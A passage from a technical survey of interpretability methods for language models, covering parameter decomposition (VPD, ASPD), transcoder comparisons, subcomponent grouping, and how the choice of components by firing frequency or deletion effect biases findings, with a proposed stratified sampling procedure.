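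Keeping only about 2 percent of the live subcomponents at each position raises the loss by 0.23 nats per token. That is a small increase for so many deletions, but it is equivalent to undoing most of the training. Random masks raise the loss less, probably because they leave the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average. Together, the small contributions of these subcomponents evidently lower the loss.

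The equivalent share of training is close to the tenth reported for a sparse autoencoder at one point in GPT-4, but the subcomponents here replace all 24 matrices at once. The comparison is loose because it assumes that both models were about equally well trained for the computation spent on them. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately did not train on masks that keep only the important subcomponents, because doing so would have given an almost perfect score without showing that the decomposition captured any more of the model.

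Adversarial masks give a much worse result. After 20 steps of optimization, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats. It rises to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At 25.3 nats, the masked model bears almost no resemblance to the original, even though the optimizer can only weaken subcomponents that the importance network rates as partly or wholly unneeded.

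Requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible set of deletions may be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. An optimizer that deletes every subcomponent with a downward shift leaves a total of about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't be judged a failure because of a set of deletions that no one would choose by accident.

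To keep the optimizer from tailoring its settings to individual passages, the researchers made it use the same settings for all 128 passages in the test. This makes it harder to attribute the high figures to noise in individual passages, so the decomposition probably has systematic faults as well. The researchers expect that much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is necessary. A deletion chosen for another reason is unlikely to match the optimizer's combination, but a subcomponent with an importance of zero may still be unsafe to delete alongside certain others.

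### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model, one whose latents each add to the output of a single layer and one whose latents can add to several. When they replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once, VPD had a lower loss than the transcoders for a given number of active units. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per block or total active parameters.

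But part of the advantage came from the training objective. VPD learns from the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output. When both were trained on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer always had the better tradeoff, although it adapted better to tests that differed from its training. On the intruder test, subcomponents with the 0.1 importance cutoff scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final predictions.

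VPD differs more clearly from transcoders in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, the number that fired at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Between transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

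Random masks discourage training from splitting a mechanism into many narrow copies. Suppose training replaced a mechanism made of two subcomponents with 50 copies, one for each kind of context, and marked only one copy as important at a time. The masks would leave many of the other copies partly on, and together they would make the output too large. This makes it less likely that a subcomponent fires in narrow contexts just because of the chosen dictionary size. A subcomponent may still have more than one meaning. For example, the first-layer subcomponent that fires on women's names also fires in scientific text.

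### What it takes to predict "her"

To find the subcomponents behind a single prediction, the researchers kept the decomposition fixed and relearned only the importances, with one chosen token as the target. For "her" after "The princess lost", they did this both with and without adversarial masks. With each set kept, the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the intact model, was:

| Set kept | All others deleted | Others masked at random | Others masked adversarially |
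|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents, found without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six form two short routes. One carries information from "princess" through the first layer's feed-forward block and the last layer's attention. Deleting that route's final subcomponent from the intact model changes the top prediction to "his". The other route starts from the verb "lost" and makes pronouns more likely.

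The model predicts "her" more confidently with these six alone because the deletions also removed subcomponents that favour other words. In the full model, something else must suppress those words, since the six can't, so the six don't fully explain the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in any search that tests a set only with everything else switched off. It also applies to Oskin's sets of eight components, which were found by keeping a few components and setting the rest at that position to zero.

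The matching prompt, "The prince lost", gave a set of 160 subcomponents for "his". It included 95 of the 150 from the other prompt at the same positions, but not those that carry the information that the princess is female. Six subcomponents were again enough to produce the pronoun when all the others were deleted. Their route from "prince" fired in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, and running the princess prompt with only those six produced "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something marks the subject as female. The idea needs further testing, because the evidence is one pair of prompts and a set that fails under adversarial masks.

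### What it takes to close an angle bracket

For the closing bracket after "< u , v", the search with adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents, and the search without those masks kept 14. Deleting both feed-forward subcomponents described earlier lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

The two subcomponents' contributions to the log-odds add up almost exactly. Deleting them separately lowers the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.33, and deleting both lowers them by 3.22. In nats, the joint loss is 2.48, more than the sum of the separate losses, 2.05, so this measure alone might suggest that each subcomponent partly compensates when the other is missing.

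The attention layers are a clearer example of how testing a set with everything else deleted can mislead. In the intact model, deleting the set's second-layer attention outputs just before the closing bracket lowers the bracket's probability to 0.015. When the researchers deleted the same outputs and kept only the rest of the 158, the probability stayed close to 1. That test alone would have suggested that the second layer's attention was irrelevant. With adversarial masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the intact model's result.

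Deleting the third layer's attention outputs at that position lowers the probability to 0.02, while the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a bracket, but no longer the correct kind. In the last layer, deleting all but one of the attention outputs in the set has little effect, leaving the probability at 0.498. Deleting the remaining one nearly destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it sets the usual size of the activations, in which case its large effect is little evidence of a role specific to brackets.

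### Mechanisms that the model uses almost everywhere

A penalty on frequent use could hide the computations a model relies on most. For example, if a model tracks sentence structure at every position, the penalty would favor splitting that mechanism into pieces that are each used less often, or leaving it out. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they argue that the network couldn't be separated into parts otherwise.

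They answer that the penalty only slightly favours rare use, and that leaving out something the model needs raises the KL divergence. With their training settings and a batch of 32,768 positions, the two penalties on a subcomponent with an importance of 1 everywhere are equivalent to about 0.0017 nats of KL divergence per position. For a subcomponent needed at 1 position in 1,000, they are equivalent to about 0.0007 nats at each position where the model uses it. The penalty per use is therefore about 2.4 times as large for the subcomponent used everywhere, but a mechanism that makes a noticeable difference to most predictions should still reduce the KL divergence by enough to outweigh the penalties.

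The small model's decomposition contains such mechanisms. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is causally important on 96.7 percent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 percent. In several heads at once, the two match most strongly when the key is only a few positions back. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this pattern. Another key subcomponent, causally important on 16 percent of tokens, marks punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. It works with the same query subcomponent to carry information forward from them.

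These examples show that VPD can find constant mechanisms despite the penalty, but it may still miss some. It is most likely to miss those that help a little everywhere and those that need many subcomponents, because each subcomponent must reduce the loss enough to outweigh its own penalty. Both kinds could contribute to the 0.23 nats lost when only the important subcomponents remain. Breaking that loss down by token and context would help identify what is missing.

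### A decomposition tied to activations

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD is hard to use on larger models because it relies on the final output, so the training signal has to pass back through every later layer. In September 2026 they proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns from the weight matrix's output instead. Each unit controls a latent, which helps rebuild the residual stream, and a subcomponent, which helps rebuild the matrix's output. The subcomponent is off whenever the latent is inactive.

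They compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on one weight matrix from each of three models. Besides the intruder test, they checked whether a subcomponent affects something related to the contexts in which it fires. For each of 200 subcomponents, they found which latent in a separately trained autoencoder it seemed to affect most. A language model then compared the passages where the subcomponent fires with those where the latent fires, and rated their meanings as different (1), uncertain (2) or similar (3). The matching score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs, so a score of 0 is no better than chance.

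| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 Small | Intruder, Gemma-2-2B | Intruder, Qwen-3-8B | Matching, GPT-2 Small | Matching, Gemma-2-2B | Matching, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

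VPD's intruder score on Gemma is exactly at chance. Its subcomponents there also fired on many of the same tokens. Pairs overlapped by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Training VPD on the matrix's output as well helped only slightly, so the location of the training signal can't explain most of the gap. The ordinary transcoder did about as well as ASPD on Qwen.

Cao and colleagues also deleted subcomponents from the weights to change a chosen latent. In Qwen, deleting ASPD's subcomponents changed the chosen latent, relative to other latents, 6.7 times as much as deleting the same number of subcomponents at random. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

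ASPD's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they may not have used the setup that suits VPD best. They used 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix, while Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 for a matrix of the same size and advise starting with no more than about twice as many as training will end up using. VPD also needs careful tuning of its importance penalty and learning rates, and its developers trained it on all of a model's matrices together.

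The tests also don't measure VPD's main aim, which is that inactive subcomponents stay harmless when some of them are switched back on. ASPD drops this requirement because Cao and colleagues found that VPD's deletion objectives had mixed or negative effects on their measures. ASPD's subcomponents are easier to read than VPD's, and deleting them has more targeted effects, but its training does not rule out the narrow, memorized pieces that adversarial masks are meant to prevent. The comparison is still good evidence that VPD's readable results on a four-layer model don't automatically carry over to larger ones.

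### Deleting subcomponents in groups

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several, so subcomponents may have to be grouped into larger components. Grouping them also changes what counts as deletable. If B and C in the invented example formed one component, a mask would weaken both equally, so they would still cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that testing subcomponents separately may therefore be stricter than necessary.

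They group subcomponents by looking for the shortest description of what the model uses at each position:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here s is the number of positions at which the model needs any member of the group, k is the number of groups, r is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α is a weight the researcher chooses. Merging two subcomponents shortens the description if the model usually needs them together, because they no longer have to be named separately, but lengthens it if the model rarely needs them together, because each then has to be listed at positions that use only the other. The method compares importances only at the same position, so it would not connect a subcomponent needed at an opening bracket with one needed at the closing bracket.

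Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tests whether joint use is a good basis for grouping subcomponents. The report was shared by Goodfire, the company behind much of the VPD work. Mayner compared ten grouping methods on 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by joint use scored 0.99, while Fisher, a method based on how subcomponents affect the output, scored −0.01. On another set of artificial decompositions, where joint use carried no information about the correct groups, Fisher scored 0.36 and joint use about zero.

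Mayner then divided the 67-million-parameter model's subcomponents into 1,024 groups by joint use and by two methods based on gradients, tangent-field and K-FAC. For each prompt, the experiment deleted the groups selected for the behaviour and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. It also switched everything off, restored only those groups and measured the share of the lost log-probability that came back. Three of the prompts gave these results:

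| Text so far | Next token | Loss and recovery, joint use | Loss and recovery, tangent-field | Loss and recovery, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prose insertion is (the internal identifier | ) | 18.26 nats, 0.994 | 4.67 nats, 0.883 | 5.69 nats, 0.916 |
| After lunch, the businesswoman returned to | her | 14.24 nats, 0.999 | 1.66 nats, −0.002 | 1.78 nats, 0.001 |
| The prose insertion is [a deterministic ordering | ] | 9.33 nats, 0.998 | 2.97 nats, 0.804 | 2.21 nats, 0.850 |

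Across 60 bracket prompts and 16 pronoun prompts, deleting subcomponents grouped by joint use lowered the correct token's log-probability by 7 to 8 nats more than deleting the other groups. Deleting single subcomponents has much smaller effects. Even deleting the two that contribute most to the angle bracket lowered its log-probability by only 2.48 nats, although on a different prompt. Deleting a group can therefore reveal dependence spread over too many subcomponents for any single deletion to show.

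However, deleting the groups based on joint use also did far more damage to unrelated text. In the bracket test, the KL divergence on that text was 6.18 nats higher than when the tangent-field groups were deleted. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would be about 8 nats from the original on average text. By the rule Mayner had set in advance, the loss of the behaviour outweighed this side effect, and the report recommends keeping joint use. But much of the 18-nat loss in the first example may come from general damage to the model.

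Subcomponents that the model needs at nearly every position are also needed together, so grouping by joint use tends to combine them. Deleting groups that include them will make the correct token less likely, whether or not the groups have anything to do with brackets. The recovery test restores the chosen groups and leaves everything else off, so it has a similar weakness, because restoring these subcomponents would help with any prediction. The pronoun result is the most informative, since the gradient-based groups recovered almost nothing there while those based on joint use recovered almost everything. To check whether the bracket groups are specific to brackets, a researcher could delete groups selected for an unrelated behaviour that harm predictions on ordinary text about as much, and measure how much of the bracket prediction survives.

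## How the choice of components changes the findings

Widely used subcomponents may account for much of the damage in Mayner's group deletions. The choice of components also matters when a researcher studies them one at a time, because a model has thousands and a researcher can examine perhaps a few hundred. Studying the components that fire most often may lead to very different conclusions about the model than studying those that fire rarely but have a large effect when they do.

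### Firing frequency times effect per firing

Suppose that deleting a component changes the model's predictions only where the component fires. Then

average rise in loss per token = firing frequency × average rise in loss per firing

Two invented components show how far apart these quantities can be:

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 20% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average rise in loss per firing (nats) | 0.01 | 4 |
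| Average rise in loss per token (nats) | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Expected firings in 10,000 tokens | 2,000 | 0.5 |

Deleting component A has ten times the effect of deleting component B on average, but deleting B has 400 times the effect where the component fires. Deleting A divides the probability of the right token by about 1.01 each time A fires, while deleting B divides it by about 55 each time B fires.

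If B's firings are independent, a researcher who examines 10,000 tokens has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing B fire. It takes about 60,000 tokens to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fire at least once, and about 400,000 to collect 20 passages where it fires.

The assumption behind the identity often fails. The bracket neuron, for example, changes a prediction several tokens after it fires. Researchers can account for this by adding up the rise in loss over the whole passage and dividing by the number of firings. But the component must also contribute nothing where it doesn't fire. A latent whose activation is exactly zero at those positions meets this condition if it is deleted by setting it to zero. A neuron with a firing threshold above zero may not, because deletion also removes its weak activity below the threshold. An attention head usually fails it because it adds something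 at every position.

Effects of opposite sign can also cancel out in an average. If deleting a component raises the loss by 0.5 nats at half of its firings and lowers it by 0.5 nats at the other half, its average effect is zero. The average absolute change in loss, or the KL divergence, would still show that the component affects the model's output.

### Ways of choosing components

| How the researcher chooses | Which of A and B is favoured | Main weakness |
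|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | Neither | Includes components that never fire |
| By firing frequency | A, by a factor of 4,000 | Misses rare components |
| By peak activation | Depends on their activations | Activation may not match the effect of deletion |
| By average deletion effect when firing | B, by a factor of 400 | Favours components measured on very few firings |
| By total deletion effect | A, by a factor of 10 | Can miss components that matter only in rare contexts |

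Peak activation is easy to record but hard to compare across components. Doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its writing direction leaves its contribution to the model unchanged. Multiplying the peak by that length corrects for this. The largest of 200,000 values also tends to be larger than the largest of 50, so a component can have a high peak just because it fires often.

Cancelling latents like those that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 can also fill the top of a ranking by total effect.

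Researchers can also favour common components without meaning to. Someone who picks passages at random and reads about a few of the components active in each will meet A about 4,000 times as often as B. A tool that lists the components active in a text therefore shows users each component roughly in proportion to how often it fires.

The most-used components might respond to punctuation, position and function words, since anything that applies to a fifth of all tokens has to be general. Rare but strong components might respond to specific phrases, names and formats. None of the studies below samples both kinds from the same model, so this contrast has not been tested directly. The evidence about the most-used components is good, but the evidence about rare, strong ones is indirect.

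### What the most-used latents contain

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, which they call dense. Most of their examples come from GemmaScope's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. By their figures, under 1 percent of the latents near the end of the model are dense, so a uniform sample of 200 would include only one or two.

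Something in the model's own activations leads an autoencoder to learn dense latents, which some researchers had suspected were a by-product of training the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the dense latents' directions from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones.

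They identified several kinds:

| What the latents follow | Where they are most common |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the text | Throughout the model |
| Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| The topic or entity that the text is currently about | Middle layers |
| The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
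| How confident the model is in its prediction | Last layers |

As expected, some latents track position, but those that track parts of speech mostly separate content words from the rest. In one pair from the third layer, one latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". Punctuation is not a separate category, although the position latents measure distance from boundaries that punctuation often marks. The widely used subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model fit the expectation better, since they direct attention to recent tokens and mark punctuation and line breaks.

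Topic latents are the hardest to interpret from the passages where they fire most strongly. In one text, a latent in the middle of the model fired on facts about casinos, and its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference. A researcher who collected such passages from many documents would see unrelated subjects and might conclude that the latents have no coherent meaning.

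Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by steering, or adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. A language model then judged whether the new text was closer to passages where one latent had fired or to passages where its partner had. For the pairs that steering affected most reliably, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the example passages came from the same text as the prompt. With examples from other texts, this rose to 53 to 80 percent. The latents may therefore represent "the current topic", whatever the topic is, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

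The confidence latents are hard to interpret because the tokens they fire on show no clear pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly ones the model rarely saw in training. However, removing the direction of one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalization fixed, so the pair seems to work by changing that scale. A deletion record grouped by next token could miss this effect, because a change in confidence affects many tokens at once, so the record would also need to include entropy.

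Latents with similar effects can also differ widely in how often they fire. In the final layer, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens that nearly all share a first letter, and only 21 of them are dense. One latent for R fires on 16 percent of tokens, while one for B, which mostly affects tokens starting with "br", fires on 0.6 percent. A researcher who examined only the latents that fire most often would miss narrower ones like the B latent.

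Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several rare properties. A sample of the most-used latents can therefore include some that track position and grammar, as expected, but also some that track topics, spelling and confidence, and many that no one can yet explain.

### Opposites and duplicates

A list of the 20 most-used latents may cover far fewer than 20 axes. Dense latents often come in pairs that read and write in almost exactly opposite directions, so each pair covers the two ends of a single axis. Most latents that fire on over 30 percent of tokens have such a partner. A researcher should interpret the two together, because each latent's firings show only half of what the axis represents.

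Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a different kind of repetition. They ranked latents by mean dominance, which is the share of the total activation that a latent contributes, averaged over positions:

mean dominance = average over positions of (the latent's activation / the sum of all latents' activations)

Like the average rise in loss, this measure is a product. It equals how often the latent fires times its average share of the activation when it fires, so a latent can score highly by firing often or by taking up much of the activation on a few tokens.

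In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (other latents with a similar writing direction) as the average active latent. In one pair from Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively in the test text, but only seven times together. Adding either latent's writing direction to the residual stream raised the same token's logit by a similar amount. These similar effects suggest that the autoencoder has divided one function by context, although the contexts alone suggest two detectors of different words.

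### Which components are easiest to interpret?

Zhang and Wang also asked whether dominant latents are harder to interpret. They sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 autoencoders. A language model wrote a label for each latent, and a judge used the label to put three passages in order of activation strength. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest.

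The difference remained among latents with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone does not explain it. Dominant latents also scored lower in artificial autoencoders where the concepts were known and no language model was needed as judge. But 2.3 percentage points is a small difference, and it varied with how the autoencoder was trained. It was 5.9 and 5.1 points in two designs that directly limit the number of active latents. In two others, dominant latents scored slightly higher, but not by a statistically significant amount. GemmaScope uses one of these last two designs, so this result gives little reason to think that dominance is why so many of its dense latents remain unexplained.

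Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. As Oskin's deletions suggested, activation is a weak basis for that description. A latent can be dominant because it reconstructs a large part of the activation, even if that part has little effect on the next token.

There is also evidence that rare latents are difficult, though for a different reason. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction in another model. This could save a researcher from searching a huge corpus for a few rare firings. They tested it on 512 latents from an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B, with 128 from each quarter of the range of firing frequencies:

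| Quarter by firing frequency | Best of eight texts makes the latent fire | Median of best text's peak activation, relative to the corpus peak |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 62% | 0.23 |
| Second | 97% | 0.94 |
| Third | 98% | 0.92 |
| Most frequent | 98% | 0.89 |

The corpus peak is a latent's highest activation in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. For most latents, eight generated texts got close to this peak, but for the rarest they usually fell far short. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction sometimes doesn't contain enough information to determine the context in which the latent fires. If so, the context has to come from real text.

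Rare names or phrases would not explain all the failures. The method failed on 29 percent of latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of those related to topics. It also did worse on a larger autoencoder of about 2 million latents, where the best of eight texts made the latent fire 18 percent of the time in the rarest quarter of latents and 79 percent in the most frequent quarter. The rarest quarter can therefore contain quite different latents in two autoencoders, even when both divide up the same layer of the same model.

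Labels written from real passages worked almost as well for rare latents as for the whole sample. Their accuracy at predicting where a latent fires was 0.774 in the rarest quarter and 0.810 overall (guessing would give 0.5). On a second set of test passages, accuracy in the rarest quarter was 0.710, but only 99 of the 128 latents could be scored because the others never fired there. The difference between the two tests was larger than the gap between rare latents and the rest.

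The most dominant quarter scored slightly worse in one study, and the rarest quarter was hardest to activate in the other. These results are compatible because the studies used different measures and tests. Neither result describes a sample of components that fire rarely but have a strong effect when deleted, since the rarest quarter includes any latent that seldom fires, whether or not deleting it matters.

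### Choosing by the effect of deletion

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) provides the closest evidence about strength. Its components are single weights, each one number in a feed-forward block. The paper compares two sparse models, trained so that about 98 or 99 percent of their weights are exactly zero, with two ordinary, dense models.

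They deleted each weight by setting it to zero and collected the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions that try to pick out those positions from nearby tokens. To test a function, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere except where the function applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the function applies − intact loss) / (loss with the weight deleted everywhere − intact loss)

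A recovery of 100 percent means that the function covers every position where the weight matters. A function that applies everywhere would also get this score, so the function must meet two more conditions: it applies to at most half of all positions, and keeping the weight only at the other positions recovers at most 25 percent of the loss. A weight counts as interpretable if its function meets both conditions and has a recovery of at least 75 percent.

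In the sparse models, weights with larger effects tended to have better explanations. About a quarter of the weights with an average effect of at least 0.0001 nats per token passed a strict version of this test, compared with 15.0 percent of all nonzero weights in one model and 9.6 percent in the other.

This average is a total effect, so it doesn't distinguish weights like A from weights like B. The successful functions pick out specific tokens, such as numbers, the words "import" and "from" in Python code, and verbs such as "called" and "shouted" in stories. These seem like the tokens we would expect from a sample of weights with rare but strong effects. But the method itself favours specific tokens, because the functions can only test tokens and their positions, and most checked a single token or its neighbour. A weight that mattered throughout legal passages would probably fail the test.

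Measurement error may also explain part of the relation between effect and interpretability, because the recovery formula divides by the total rise in loss. If each measured difference in loss can be wrong by 0.000001 nats, recovery is uncertain by about one percentage point for a weight with an effect of 0.0001 nats, and by about 50 points for a weight with an effect of 0.000002 nats. A weak weight could have a simple role and still fail because the researcher can't measure its effect accurately enough. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that such weights may give too little signal, and suggest that some may have roles that their functions can't express.

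### Common and rare heads

A component can also be common in the sense that many different searches find it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses this measure to study contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they don't answer the question. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes the model more likely to predict "Tokyo".

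They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose deletion reduces this effect, with a separate search for each of 19 relations, such as capitals, materials and parts of objects. They then ranked the heads by how many of the searches had selected them. Deleting a set of heads should increase the right answer's lead over the distracting one. They measured this as a fraction of the lead that the distracting sentence had taken away:

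| Heads deleted | 20 heads | 40 heads | 80 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common heads, selected by many searches | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |
| Rare heads, selected by few searches | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| Heads selected for the relation being tested | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |

A value of 1 means that deletion exactly restores the lead, and a higher value means that it overshoots. The common heads worked almost as well as those selected for each relation, so relations that seem to use different heads share much of the same mechanism.

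Rare heads can matter even when their average effect is small. A head that fully restored the lead for one relation and did nothing for the other 18 would average only 0.053. In a separate experiment, Zheng and Shi divided the heads into those shared across relations, those specific to a family of relations and those specific to a single relation. Deleting the shared heads increased the right answer's lead by 2.94 logits, and deleting the heads specific to the relation still increased it by 1.16. This difference resembles the one between A and B, with relations in place of token positions.

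Deleting the widely shared heads, which were found by a search over all relations together, left the model's ordinary answers nearly intact, while deleting the heads found for single relations did more harm on average. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that help answer questions about that relation, whereas a search over many relations favours heads that do the copying.

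### Choosing and measuring on the same text

Any sample of extremes exaggerates how extreme its members are. Suppose that 10,000 components all have the same true effect of 0.1 nats per firing, and that the effect of a single firing varies around this with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. A researcher estimates each component's average effect and picks the one with the largest. Assuming normally distributed errors, the winner will on average appear to have this effect:

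| Firings measured per component | Standard error (nats) | Apparent effect of the top component (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

On new text, the top component's effect will be about 0.1 nats in every case. If the population includes components of all three kinds, almost all of those at the top of the list will be ones that fired four times. A researcher could therefore collect a sample of components that fire rarely and appear to have strong effects, even from a model where all components are equally strong.

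Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured a similar inflation. They generated up to 100 functions for each weight and kept the one that scored best, so a function could win by fitting accidents of the text. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
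| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

More than half of the apparent successes in Pythia disappeared on new text, but few did in the sparse code model. The last column uses a stricter rule, which requires a weight's average score over ten samples to be reliably high, so inflation alone doesn't explain the further drop. Across the repeated samples, lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47 percent in Pythia. About half of the variation in Pythia therefore depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

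### Components with few firings or none

New text removes the bias, but a rare component's average effect is still hard to estimate precisely. Suppose B's effect per firing has a standard deviation of 3 nats. After five firings, which take about 100,000 tokens to collect, the 95 percent confidence interval for its average effect is about 4 ± 3.7 nats. After 50 firings, from a million tokens, it is 4 ± 0.9. If several firings come from the same document, the true uncertainty is larger, because their effects are likely to be similar.

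A component that doesn't fire in a sample may still be in use. If it never fires in 10,000 independent positions, the 95 percent upper limit on its frequency is about 3 in 10,000, six times B's actual frequency.

Labels for components that rarely fire can also score better than they should. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01 percent of tokens. A test on 1,000 random positions has about a 90 percent chance of including no firings. A label that mentions only Socrates will then appear perfect, since it correctly predicts that the latent fires at none of those positions. Their ranking test avoids this by always including passages with low, medium and high activation.

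Uniform samples can also include many components that the model hardly ever needs. About three-quarters of the subcomponents in the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues are not alive in this sense, so a uniform sample of 200 would contain about 149 of them. If the researcher counted these as uninterpretable, the model would look much harder to understand than it is.

Counting unused parts as successes is equally misleading. A weight of zero is easy to explain, and about 99 percent of the weights in the sparse code model are zero. Including them would raise the proportion of interpretable weights from 15 percent to over 99 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude them from their rates.

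Other missing data may be harder to notice. In the experiment with generated texts, the language model that wrote the labels refused some requests because of their content. Most refusals involved the rarest quarter of latents, where only 97 of 128 could be scored from generated text. A comparison limited to scored latents would leave out many of the cases it was meant to study.

### A stratified sample

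A stratified sample divides the components into groups and draws from each group separately. This lets a researcher include A and B in the same study without reading thousands of components. One way to do it is:

1. Run the model on a large set of documents and count how often each component fires. A single run covers all of them. Set aside those with too few firings to measure, and report how many there are.
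2. Divide the rest into bands by firing frequency, for example above 10 percent, from 0.1 to 10 percent, and below 0.1 percent.
3. Draw a few hundred components at random from each band. Estimate each one's average deletion effect per firing, using at most one firing from each document.
4. Divide each band into components with strong and weak effects, and choose the same number at random from each half.
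5. Collect the firing contexts, firing tokens and deletion effects again from new documents, and use only these for the findings.

The most-used sample then comes from the top band, and the rare-but-strong sample is the strong half of the bottom band. If two chosen latents are opposites or near-duplicates, the researcher can count them as one and draw a replacement.

Measuring each component on a sample of 50 firings takes less compute than measuring every component on the whole corpus. Finding 50 firings of B requires running the model on about a million tokens, but the same run also finds firings of every other component. The researcher then reruns only 50 passages with B deleted. For A, 50 randomly chosen firings out of 200,000 are enough for a first estimate, although measuring an average effect as small as 0.01 nats may take many more.

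Some components chosen as strong will turn out to be weak on the new documents. They should stay in the strong group. If the researcher drops them, the new documents become part of the selection and the remaining effects are inflated again.

Drawing equal numbers from each band also means that the sample's overall average doesn't describe the model. Suppose the labels turn out to be accurate for these invented shares of each band:

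| Band | Components in the model | Average firing frequency | Labels that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| Middle | 6,900 | 0.5% | 70% |
| Rare | 3,000 | 0.005% | 50% |

The simple average of label accuracy across the three bands is 53 percent. Weighting each band by its number of components gives 64 percent, which is the share of the model's components with accurate labels. Weighting by the number of firings gives 59 percent, which is the chance that the label is accurate for a randomly chosen firing. The component average measures how much of the model someone can interpret, while the firing average is more useful to someone reading the components active in a passage. Rare components have 30 percent of the weight in the component average but only 0.3 percent in the firing average, so a large improvement in their labels would hardly change the firing average.

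## Writing an interpretation from the three records and testing it

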